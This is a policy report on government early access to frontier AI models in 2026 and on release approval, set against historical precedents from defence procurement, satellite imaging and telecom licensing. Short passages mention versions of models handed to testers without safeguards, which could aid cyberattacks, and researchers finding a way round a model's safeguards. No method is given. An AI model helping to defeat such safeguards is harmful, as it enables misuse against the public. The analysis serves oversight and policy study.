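# Early government access to frontier AI models and permission to release them

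## What governments receive and what developers receive

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers of the most capable AI models to give the US government access up to 30 days before selected partners. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released that week. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

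Within a month, the same government had asked to use new models first and had decided who else could use them. These were frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A government may want early access for oversight, to find dangers before the public encounters them. It may also want a capability advantage, the ability to do things with a model that rivals, allies or the public cannot yet do. Which of these purposes does early access mainly serve? And do developers grant it to obtain release approval, meaning a government's formal or informal consent to a model's release, whether or not the law requires that consent?

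Three agencies come up repeatedly in this section. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers intelligence and defends government networks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them for the British government.

### Forms of access

Early access is a government's use of a model before its general release. Priority access is a right to service ahead of other users. Exclusive access is the use of a model, or a version of it, that others cannot use for a period.

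Early access and exclusive access can overlap. Under the June order (Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), the government would get early access and would be the only outside user until the first partner received the model. Exclusive access can also continue after a launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. The public got Fable 5 on launch day, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

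What a government can do with its access depends on what the developer provides. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the kinds of access by how much they help an outside tester. The middle column below draws largely on that paper, and the right-hand column is inference.

| What the government receives | Value for testing | Value for operations |
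|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | Shows what ordinary users could do, though safeguards may hide the model's real ceiling | The public product, some weeks early |
| Queries to a version without safeguards | Shows what the model could do for someone who defeated the safeguards | Help with tasks, hacking included, that the public version refuses |
| Further training, and a view of the model's internal workings | Can expose abilities that questioning alone misses | A model adapted to the agency's own work |
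| Internal documents | Lets testers check the developer's claims and find its blind spots | Little, apart from clues to getting round the safeguards |
| The weights (the trained parameters that make up the model) | All the model access above, on the tester's own machines | Private use that the developer can neither watch nor switch off |

Access that allows only shallow testing can still be very useful in operations. Charnock and colleagues place the version without safeguards in their shallowest class, "black-box" access, because the tester still only types questions and reads answers. Yet for a hacking unit, this version may be the most valuable thing to receive other than the weights, and Charnock and colleagues also warn that a malicious evaluator could use it to help with a cyberattack. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI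 Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI.

Handing over the weights is harder to justify by testing alone. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can give testers access to a model's internals through a controlled interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. An agency might still have a legitimate reason to want its own copy, since its test questions may be secret, and CAISI's agreements provide for testing in classified environments. NIST did not say in its announcement whether weights move to government machines for this testing.

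### What the developer may get

The most obvious return for developers is approval to release a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July, after the White House cleared the launch based on technical testing and talks with the company, according to an Axios report cited in Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). Developers may also hope for a faster decision. OpenAI defended the limited launch in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", but added that such a process should not become the default.

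Government contracts are a slower and less visible reward. The June order doesn't penalise companies for staying out, but *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, warns that those that decline may find it harder to win government contracts or be selected as trusted partners. (A trusted partner is an organisation chosen to use one of the order's "covered" models before general release.) *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, similarly describes early-access status as a possible "procurement advantage" for the developer that grants it.

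Finally, developers can receive relief from a sanction, and Anthropic is the main example. The Commerce Department lifted its controls after 18 days, and Anthropic announced a larger programme of cooperation on the same day. The company could also report that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", which was useful because the government had just taken its product off the market.

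### Exchange, threat or shared interest

When a government receives access and a developer receives approval, this does not show that they traded one for the other, because three different relationships could produce the same sequence of events.

An exchange is explicit when officials tell the developer that their consent depends on access. A contract, licence or letter stating both terms would prove it. The closest example is Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 30 June to Anthropic, quoted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. Lutnick lifted the controls but reserved the right to bring back a licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He named three commitments: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity.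 Lutnick therefore made consent conditional in writing, but early access is not named among the three commitments. Anthropic promised that separately in its own announcement, which offered designated government partners "expanded early access", along with staff and computing power.

The two documents share a date, so it is reasonable to infer that they form a single bargain, but some reporting doesn't fit that reading well. Officials told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once it had dealt with the government's security concerns, according to people familiar with the talks whom Fortune (2026) cited from Bloomberg. A regulator can ask for such a repair without wanting the model for itself.

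Under an implied threat, nobody states a condition, but the developer agrees because it knows what officials could do to it. Good evidence of this would be an internal memo or testimony showing that executives weighed a refusal against a penalty, or a run of cases in which companies that refused fared worse. OpenAI's limited launch is the most obvious candidate. The request became public 13 days after the block on Anthropic, and Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cited a source who said Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved the model. RUSI commented on the block that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". Yet the same Axios source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, and OpenAI described its situation as voluntary. Neither account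 includes a stated penalty for refusing. The timing makes pressure plausible but doesn't show that it occurred.

A government's threat to a developer may have nothing to do with the release. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy. A developer with defence contracts therefore also has to consider the risk of losing them.

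The remaining possibility is that the developer wanted the testing anyway. Evidence for this would be access that began before the pressure did, or access on similar terms for bodies with no power over the release. Anthropic has some of both. It said its voluntary testing with US agencies went back nearly two years, and in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it reported that AISI and several private organisations had also tested the model's safeguards before launch. None of those outsiders could have stopped an American release. Shared interest therefore explains the older testing well, but it explains the promises of 30 June less well, since Anthropic described them as partly new proposals and published them on the day the controls ended.

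### Five tests

Officials' motives are rarely on record, so looking at how an arrangement works is more useful. Five questions help distinguish oversight from advantage.

1. Does the body that tests the model also use it in operations? The NSA hacks and eavesdrops abroad. Defense One (2026) reported in May that the agency had been testing Mythos, and a month earlier Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) had described it as using Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic held back from the public. Both reports rest on unnamed sources, and "testing" and "using" may be two words for one activity. CAISI has no hacking mission, but the interagency group through which it works draws on the Defense Department among others, according to the article *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The answer depends on who sits at the keyboard and who receives the results, and the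 agency named on the agreement may be a poor guide to either.

2. Does anything confine the government's use to testing? The June order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on use and nondisclosure, and leaves their content to a later framework. A contract clause would be some evidence of a limit, and a record of what the agency actually did would be better. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries that would produce one: accounts that expire automatically, access only to what the task needs, and logs of every operation. Operational use is not improper in itself. NSPM-11 calls for the "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models by security agencies, in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), and agencies may buy such models as other customers do. The trouble begins if they start operational work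 under a testing agreement, before anyone else can buy.

3. Do officials publish their criteria and findings? Under the June order the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those above a classified threshold of cyber capability. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, where the AI Office's powers to demand information and evaluate models stand in a published statute. As for findings, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, and the reports prompted a letter of concern, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). Secrecy did not begin there: the earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency either, as the Congressional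 Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some of it is defensible, because a full test transcript can teach an attacker. That is a good reason to withhold an exploit and a much weaker one to withhold the general grounds on which a model counts as dangerous.

4. Can the findings change a release? Testers need enough time to find something, and someone must then be able to act on it. With three weeks or less, Charnock and colleagues argue, evaluators usually catch only the obvious problems; AISI had less than a week with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice sets 20 business days for most evaluations, and a full 30-day window would roughly match it. Fable 5 is an awkward case. US officials helped to test its safeguards before launch, and the launch went ahead. What led to the block was a report by researchers at Amazon,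 who had found a way round the safeguards. Anthropic then built a new filter, which CAISI tested before the model returned. Government testing had a part in the repair, but the finding that stopped the model did not come from early access.

5. Who must wait, and what ends the wait? A delay for the sake of oversight should end when the testers have finished and the developer has fixed what they found. A delay that lasts longer, or that falls on people for reasons unrelated to the risk they pose, looks more like the protection of a lead. When Lutnick let a list of approved organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June, he kept the right to change that list "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). OpenAI objected to its own limited launch because the delay kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among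 others. Those are people whom a purely protective policy would want to serve early.

### Why one arrangement can do both

An arrangement can do well on some of these questions and badly on others, and in cybersecurity this is close to unavoidable. To measure whether a model can break into software, a tester has to ask it to try. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source code beneath Google's Chrome browser. The model found bugs and some components of an attack, but it did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. A government tester who ran the same exercise could find real flaws in software that millions of people use. The agency could then report the flaws so that the browser makers can repair them for everyone, or keep them as a possible way into other people's computers, and the testing would be the same in either case.

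Agencies can likewise use the head start for both defense and attack. Having a model thirty days before anyone else gives them time to find and patch security holes in hospitals, banks and their own networks. They can also use it during that time against foreign targets whose defenders do not have it.

Keeping the operators out would also have a drawback, because the people who know best how to attack a network are often the best judges of whether a model can. For that reason, Lawfare, a site on law and national security, said the national cyber director's proposal for an evaluation centre within the intelligence community made a good deal of sense. Other officials told CNN, in a report that KQ2 carried, that only CAISI had the right staff for the work and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate it.

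## Defence priority orders and exclusive purchases, 1950 to 2020

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, has given the US government a legal right to have its orders filled before a supplier's other orders. The original Act also covered requisitioning property, setting prices and wages, and settling labour disputes, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953. It kept the part on priorities and allocations, known as Title I, which agencies still use routinely.

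### How a rated order works

Section 101 of the Act, printed in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the President put defence contracts ahead of all others and make any capable company accept them. It also lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which means deciding who gets how much of something as well as who gets it first.

Agencies mostly rely on the first power, which they use under regulations that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. BIS updated and expanded these regulations in *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). The Act requires agencies to issue such rules through the ordinary public rule-making procedure.

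A purchase under these rules is called a "rated order". According to a Department of Commerce guide (2025), a rated order must contain a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature, and a statement that the order is for national defence and that the supplier has to follow the rules. If any of these is missing, the order is an ordinary one.

Priority orders carry one of two ratings under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations*. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. The vast majority of Pentagon contracts carry a DO rating and very few programmes get DX, according to the industry association NDIA, so a rating is not a sign of an emergency.

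The supplier has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. Normally it must accept, whatever other orders it has already taken. If it can't meet the delivery date, it must refuse that date and offer to accept the order for the earliest date it can meet. It can't refuse a date because it has promised the same slot to a commercial customer. The supplier may turn the order down, giving its reason in writing, if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment. In practice, the government therefore pays on roughly the same terms as other customers.

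Once the supplier accepts a rated order, it delays any unrated orders that conflict with it, and delays DO orders that conflict with DX ones. The supplier also places rated orders with its own American suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order, which extends the priority down the supply chain. A supplier that followed the regulations has legal protection against compensation claims from customers whose deliveries are late, but not if it gave priority to an order that lacked a required element.

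The regulations have no force outside the United States. Congress has to keep renewing the Act, and has done so at least 53 times, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count, with lapses in 1990–91 and in October and November 2025. Agencies can't issue new rated contracts during a lapse, as the law firm Haynes Boone explained in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Act was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its August text for a stopgap law, and President Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). That law funds the government only until 11 December.

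### What the Act would cover if the product were a model

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) after the Defense Secretary threatened to use the Act in a contract dispute. He regards it as settled that the government could go to the front of the line for a developer's service and get the same product as everyone else, only sooner. Agencies already use priority ratings to buy software and IT services.

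A developer with enough computing power can serve any number of customers at once, so a rated order would help an agency only when capacity ran short. It would do little for an agency that wanted something other customers couldn't have.

An unreleased model is a harder case because the regulations let a supplier refuse an order for "an item not supplied". A developer could plausibly say this of a model still in testing, or of a version without safeguards that it doesn't sell to anyone. The Commerce Department can direct otherwise, and Rozenshtein reports that some agencies read the Act as covering products a company doesn't ordinarily make. He also cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, who thinks Congress would have needed to state this clearly and didn't. The government's power under the Act is therefore most open to dispute when it seeks early access,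 which the June order asks developers to give voluntarily.

If an agency instead wanted a released model without the developer's contractual limits on its use, the government would call this the same product on different terms, while the developer would say it had never offered such a product. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government, but he considers neither argument decisive. An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product and because training choices may count as protected speech. One expert told Courthouse News that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service.

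Exclusive access would probably require the allocation power, which presidents have barely used since the Korean War. The Act bars the President from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the President finds that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship in that market. Trump found in March 2020 that ventilators and protective equipment met this standard. The same finding would be awkward for a model because a developer doesn't run out of copies, although the computing power to run them can be scarce. It is also unclear whether software counts as a "material".

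The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition on every use of Title I, but section 101 requires them only for control of the civilian market, not for ordinary rated orders. A House bill would limit the priority power to declared emergencies and disasters. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate companion bill by mid-August.

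Section 101 also has no general requirement that companies get consent before selling a new product. A supplier that has filled its rated orders can sell to any buyer it chooses.

### The Ikonos purchase

Satellite imaging is a closer parallel, because the government controlled both the permission to operate and a large share of the demand. A 1992 law required private operators of imaging satellites to hold a licence. A 1994 presidential directive opened the market for sharp images, but it also let the Commerce Secretary limit what licensees collected and distributed, on grounds of national security or foreign policy. This power became known as shutter control, as Rowberg explained to Congress in *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* (2002). A company that wanted to fly a satellite explicitly accepted possible wartime restrictions as a condition of its licence.

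Space Imaging, a Colorado company, launched Ikonos on those terms in 1999. The satellite could show objects about a metre across, and in early October 2001 no other commercial satellite could match it.

The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001. The Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA) bought exclusive rights to every Ikonos image of the region rather than invoke shutter control. The contract was worth more than $1.9 million, according to AFCEA's *Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations*, with a charge of $20 per square kilometre for images delivered. It ran month by month and covered pictures taken since 11 September. NIMA renewed it on 5 November on the same payment terms, including a minimum order of 10,000 square kilometres, and said it would keep the pictures from the public until at least 5 January 2002, as UPI (2001) reported. The full cost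 is uncertain. NIMA refused to tell UPI what it had paid, and The Nation's *Their Spy in the Sky* put the price at $2 million a month or more.

Because the images were unclassified, NIMA could share them with coalition partners without revealing what its secret satellites could do, and pilots could rehearse missions in simulations built from them. Neither use required exclusive rights. FlightGlobal reported that the deal was meant to keep the images from third parties, and that the government's own satellites already took pictures with a resolution of nearly ten centimetres.

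There was a security case for that too, since an enemy might have used the pictures to follow American preparations. Buying them also avoided a legal problem, because a commercial contract gave news organisations no shutter control order to challenge. They regarded such orders as prior restraint, a form of censorship that American courts rarely allow, and the Radio-Television News Directors Association had said it would sue the first time the government issued one.

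Robert Ménard of Reporters Without Borders called the contract "disguised censorship" in a Nieman Reports article that compared it with wartime purchases of tungsten to keep the metal from Nazi Germany. The article also repeated a more serious charge from the Guardian's Duncan Campbell, who reported that officials had backdated the purchase. He said they decided on it around 10 October, after news organisations had tried to buy images of a site where bombing had reportedly killed many civilians.

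Space Imaging's chief executive, John Copple, gave a different account. He told AFCEA that the company had started the talks, and that the two sides had been discussing bulk purchases since August, before the attacks on New York and Washington. Both accounts could be partly true. The August talks explain why NIMA got a volume deal and a high priority, but not why the deal excluded all other buyers.

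NIMA let the contract lapse on 5 December and confirmed in January that it would not renew, because "the situation had changed", according to *News briefs* (2002), a digest of space reporting. The Federation of American Scientists (2002) noted that by late February Space Imaging was offering the withheld pictures to any customer. SpaceNews reported that a year later NIMA gave the company a much larger contract for images of the whole world, worth at least $120 million over three years. There is no evidence that this was a reward for the 2001 contract, and federal policy already favoured buying commercial imagery. Still, Rowberg had described an industry that had never turned a profit and depended largely on government purchases, so a company in it had an obvious reason to agree when its main customer asked for exclusivity.

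### The 2020 licensing rules

Rowberg warned in January 2002 that shutter control and exclusive purchases would both become less effective as other countries launched satellites that took sharper images. In 2020 the Commerce Department came to much the same view about licence restrictions. NOAA, which issues the licences, estimated in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) that more than 250 foreign imaging systems had begun operating or been planned since 2006. American radar satellites could not collect images finer than half a metre, while some foreign competitors sold them at 24 centimetres.

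The new rules sort satellites by whether anyone else already sells comparable data. If foreign operators do, the satellite is in Tier 1 and shutter control doesn't apply to it. If only other American licensees do, it is in Tier 2 and must obey temporary orders to limit its imaging. If nobody does, it is in Tier 3, where the Defense and State Departments can ask for extra conditions lasting one year. They can seek two one-year extensions, and any extension after that needs a request from the Secretary of Defense or State. A satellite moves to a lower tier when foreign competitors start selling comparable data.

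The eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) shows the regulation still in force in August 2026. Under it, the year of restrictions can start on the day the company first gives the government data good enough to evaluate what the satellite can do. An operator therefore has a reason to show its product to officials early, because the restrictions will then end sooner. The published terms explicitly link early access to freedom to sell. NOAA said the temporary conditions were meant to give the government time to adapt its operations to the new technology. Officials must decide on a licence within 60 days, and the Office of Space Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership* adds that they can't impose further conditions once they have issued it.

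### How these differ from an informal request

A rated order rests on a statute, sets a price and a delivery date, and leaves a document that a court can review. Rozenshtein expects that a developer would comply with a contested order under protest and ask a judge to suspend it, which can happen within days. An official can instead ask a developer for early access without relying on a statute, setting an end date or paying, and the developer then has no order to appeal.

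The Ikonos contract had a price and a term, but nobody outside the deal had an obvious way to contest it. The payment protected Space Imaging's income but did not help the newspapers, which could no longer buy pictures and were the ones with a constitutional argument. A formal purchase can therefore be fair to the supplier while removing the review that would have protected everyone else.

A statute can also have an effect without being used. Rozenshtein quotes Baker's remark that the mere "availability of potential authority" can be enough to get a result through consultation. An informal request therefore carries some pressure when the official making it could issue a rated order.

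The five tests set out earlier give the following results.

| Test | Rated order | Ikonos purchase | 2020 licensing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tester also use the product in operations? | There is no tester, only a buyer | There is no tester; NIMA supplied the forces at war | Commerce decides, but the Defense Department proposes conditions |
| Is government use confined to testing? | No | No; the licence allowed wide sharing among allies | Partly; the regulation ties the data to evaluation |
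| Are criteria and findings public? | The rules are | Some contract terms were; the price was disputed | The tiers and time limits are |
| Can findings change a release? | No | No findings, but NIMA controlled what came out | Yes, through temporary conditions |
| Who waits, and until when? | Customers with conflicting orders, until the supplier can fit them in | Every other customer, until NIMA consented | Buyers of a new kind of image, usually for up to three years |

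Rated orders and the Ikonos purchase hardly count as oversight, and the government did not present them as safety reviews. The 2020 rules come closer, but they don't measure danger directly. Commerce first proposed sorting satellites by risk, but switched to the availability of similar data after companies objected. It reasoned that restricting an American satellite can't prevent a harm that a foreign one makes possible anyway. By the same reasoning, the government would lift restrictions on an AI model once a foreign developer released a comparable open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, even if the danger had not decreased.

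## Telecommunications licences with government access conditions, 1990s to 2020

Federal agencies have more leverage over telephone and cable companies than over ordinary defence suppliers, because a carrier can't operate without a licence. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an independent agency, licenses carriers, radio stations and the undersea cables that land in the United States. A company needs the FCC's approval to transfer those licences to a new owner, and the FCC must first find that the transfer serves the public interest.

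In 1997 the FCC began to presume that carriers from other World Trade Organization countries posed no threat to competition, but it deferred to the executive branch on national security and law enforcement. Lawyers from the Justice Department, the FBI and the Defense Department, and later from Homeland Security, reviewed the carriers' applications together as a group informally known as Team Telecom (FCC 2020). Team Telecom negotiated agreements with foreign buyers, such as Deutsche Telekom when it bought the mobile carrier VoiceStream in 2001, and the FCC made its approval conditional on compliance.

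### Thirteen months at the FCC

Global Crossing owned a fibre-optic network connecting 27 countries. It went bankrupt in January 2002, and ST Telemedia, a company ultimately owned by the government of Singapore, agreed to pay $250 million for 61.5% of its successor. The companies applied to the FCC in August. In October the Justice Department and the FBI asked the FCC to delay its decision until the security agencies had resolved their concerns, according to the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2003). The applicants had made the same request in their filing, presumably because they expected the FCC to wait anyway.

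The following spring, they wanted a decision by 30 April 2003. FCC staff replied that they couldn't meet that date unless the agencies withdrew their request in time. The agencies and the companies reached an agreement on 24 September. The Justice Department and the FBI filed it two days later, and the FCC approved the transfer on 8 October.

The security talks were only one cause of the delay. A second investor, Hutchison Telecommunications, dropped out in April, the applicants had to amend their filings, and the last public comment period ran until 18 August. Still, the FCC gave its approval just 12 days after the agencies were satisfied.

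Under the Global Crossing agreement, the agencies would have "no objection" to the transfer if the FCC made compliance with the agreement a condition of its approval. The Attorney General and the secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security also promised, with some exceptions, not to oppose the investment before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks. The agreement covered both government access and conditional consent, while Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 made consent conditional but did not mention early access.

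The FCC made no security judgement of its own. Two competitors for Global Crossing's assets, IDT and XO, wanted the public to be able to comment on the agencies' findings. The FCC refused because it had no policy or practice of asking for such comments. It warned that some of the terms, if applied broadly, "would have significant consequences for the telecommunications industry", and said it would consider later agreements case by case.

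### What Global Crossing had to provide

Officials could visit any part of the company's American network with 30 minutes' notice to check that the company was keeping to the agreement, while its other visitors generally had to apply in writing seven days ahead. Officials could also ask for information about the company's security at any time.

Domestic communications on the network had to pass through a facility in the United States where agencies could carry out surveillance under American legal orders, and the company had to help them. It could store messages, customer records and call data only in the United States, and had to keep billing records for at least 18 months. It couldn't give customer data to a foreign government without the Justice Department's written consent or an American court order.

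The staffing terms extended to senior executives and the board. The company had to nominate at least three people to receive surveillance orders, all US citizens who held security clearances or were eligible for them. The heads of network operations and security, the general counsel and the executive in charge of hiring also had to be US citizens who held clearances or applied for them, and the agencies could object to each appointment. ST Telemedia nominated eight of the ten directors, but four of them had to be "security directors", independent US citizens whom the agencies could veto. The security officer generally couldn't tell his superiors about surveillance orders unless they were security directors.

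| What the company had to do | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Admit officials to network sites and security offices | 30 minutes' notice |
| Have a contact available to accept surveillance orders | 24 hours a day, seven days a week |
| Tell the Justice Department about a foreign government's request for customer data | 5 business days |
| Report a breach of the agreement or unlawful surveillance | 10 days |
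| Name the contacts for surveillance orders | 14 days after the deal closed |
| Give the agencies a full description of the domestic network | 30 days after the deal closed |

The agreement required the company to set up its network so that it could carry out surveillance orders "in an effective, efficient, and unimpeded fashion", but set no deadline in hours. If the company broke the agreement, the agencies could sue, ask the FCC to revoke its licences, or try to bar it from government contracts.

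### Protection from Singapore or access for Washington

Some of these terms were meant to keep a foreign government out. An owner in Singapore might have learned whom the FBI was wiretapping, or moved customer records beyond the reach of American courts. The agreement would also lapse if foreign ownership fell below 10% and no foreign owner had control, although the agencies could keep it in force on security grounds.

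The Washington Post described a different purpose in a 2013 article, which a mailing list reproduced as Infowarrior's *The USG's 'Team Telecom' of surveillance*. The Post reported that the government had worried about losing access to the cables it needed for spying, and that the agencies demanded "an internal corporate cell of American citizens with government clearances", whose jobs included making sure that surveillance requests "got fulfilled quickly and confidentially". It also called the agreement a model for later deals. The FCC's *Agreement* with the Indian carrier VSNL, for example, opens with the same statements about national security and law enforcement.

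Level 3, which had since bought Global Crossing, replied that nothing in the agreement could make it cooperate in unauthorised surveillance, and that it only had to comply with "lawful U.S. process", according to the Benton Institute's *Level 3 says Global Crossing deal with U.S. did not allow for snooping*. The agreement's text supports Level 3 on this point, and the company kept its right to challenge an order. But "lawful process" covered "authorizations" as well as court orders, so how much surveillance the agreement made possible depended on what the law allowed, and part of that law was secret. The agreement made the agencies' existing surveillance powers faster and quieter to use, without giving them new ones.

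Global Crossing is the closest precedent for a developer that gives early access in return for release approval, because the government had a real security concern about the deal, could hold it up, and used the occasion to improve its own access. The main difference is that the law required Global Crossing to get the FCC's consent.

### Deadlines in the 2020 order

Team Telecom worked without binding deadlines for more than two decades. In 2016, the FCC proposed a 90-day review period with one 90-day extension. President Trump set longer limits on 4 April 2020 in Executive Order 13913, *Establishing the Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation*.

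The order turned the group into a formal committee of the Attorney General, who chairs it, and the secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security. The committee has 120 days for a first review and another 90 for a second assessment if standard conditions can't deal with the risks. The Department of Justice's *Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation* adds that complex cases in which officials disagree get extra time.

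The 120 days start only when the chair decides that the applicant has answered all the committee's questions. The law firm HWG (2020) pointed out that the order put no limit on this earlier stage, so the committee could keep asking questions "for months or years" before the clock started. Later in 2020, the FCC partly reduced the problem by deciding that applicants should answer a standard set of questions at the outset, but the chair still decides when the answers are complete.

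The order also requires the committee to support any recommendation to deny a licence or attach conditions with a written risk analysis and "credible evidence" of a risk to national security or law enforcement. The Director of National Intelligence must assess the threat in each case but has no vote on the committee. The FCC still makes the final decision.

By majority vote, the committee can also review a licence that a company already holds and recommend that the FCC add conditions to it or revoke it, even if the company has broken no agreement. A carrier therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the agencies after it gets its licence.

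### FirstNet

The government can also pay for special access. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, when police and firefighters in New York struggled to communicate, public safety groups campaigned for a national network of their own. In 2012 Congress created the First Responder Network Authority, known as FirstNet, and gave it $7 billion and a licence for 20 megahertz of radio spectrum.

In March 2017, FirstNet chose AT&T to build and run the network under a 25-year contract. AT&T got the use of the frequencies and up to $6.5 billion in federal money, which FirstNet would pay as the company met its construction targets over the first five years. Over the life of the contract, AT&T expected to spend about $40 billion and also agreed to pay FirstNet about $18 billion, mostly for reinvestment in the network.

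In return, AT&T had to give emergency services priority, which puts their calls and data ahead of other customers' when the network is busy, and pre-emption, which moves other users off the network when it is full. AT&T introduced pre-emption in December 2017 and said it would never cut off anyone's 911 call. When emergency services don't need the capacity, AT&T can sell it to its ordinary customers.

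AT&T was free not to bid, and Congress had set the main terms in a public law. The government asked for a service that other people would notice only when the network was crowded. The exchange may even have been generous to AT&T, because Verizon announced in August 2017 that it would offer emergency services priority and pre-emption without any of FirstNet's money or frequencies. (Verizon did have a commercial reason, since it was about to lose some of those customers.)

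A similar contract for AI would guarantee computing capacity to an agency during an emergency. This would be priority access in the strict sense, and the developer wouldn't have to withhold a model from anyone.

### Naval radar in the 3.5 GHz band

The US Navy uses radar in part of the band from 3,550 to 3,700 megahertz. When officials first considered opening the band to businesses, they proposed protecting the radar with exclusion zones along the coasts, where about 60% of Americans live. In 2015, the FCC adopted a less wasteful solution that divides users into three tiers.

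1. Existing users come first. These include naval radar and some satellite ground stations, and everyone else must avoid interfering with them.
2. Companies that buy priority licences come next. Each licence covers a 10-megahertz channel in one county for ten years, under terms that the FCC revised in 2018. An auction of these licences raised about $4.6 billion in 2020.
3. Anyone with approved equipment can use whatever is left, without buying a licence. These users have no protection from interference by the tiers above them.

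Automated databases assign the frequencies, and sensors along the coast monitor for ships' radar. When a sensor detects a ship, the database has five minutes to move nearby transmitters to another channel or shut them down. The transmitters can use the channel again once the ship has gone. The Navy doesn't need to announce where its ships are, and the FCC forbids the sensor operators to keep or disclose information about ship movements beyond what the system needs.

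The government keeps priority in the band but blocks other users only where and when the radar is operating. It can do this because interference is physical and a sensor can measure it. An intelligence agency's copy of a model, by contrast, works just as well if a million other people are using the same model, so there is no technical reason to make other users wait.

### When a permit condition goes too far

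American courts have a test for whether a government may demand something in return for a permit. It comes from land disputes and rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it.

In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family wanted to replace a small beach house with a bigger one. The commission agreed, on condition that they let the public walk across their beach. It argued that the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Supreme Court saw no connection between the lost view and the condition, since a path for people already on the beach does nothing for people who can't see the ocean from the road. The Court held that a condition must have an "essential nexus" with the harm that would justify refusing the permit, and that without one the restriction is "an out-and-out plan of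 extortion".

*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much a government can demand in return for a permit. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge her plumbing supply shop, and the city asked her to give up about a tenth of her land for a public greenway and a cycle path. These had some connection with flooding and traffic, but the city hadn't shown that the bigger shop would cause enough of either to justify the demand. The Court required "rough proportionality" between the demand and the effects of the development, and the city had to show this for the individual case.

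In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court extended the test to demands for money and to applicants denied a permit for refusing a condition. Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent that officials who feared lawsuits might stop negotiating and deny permits instead.

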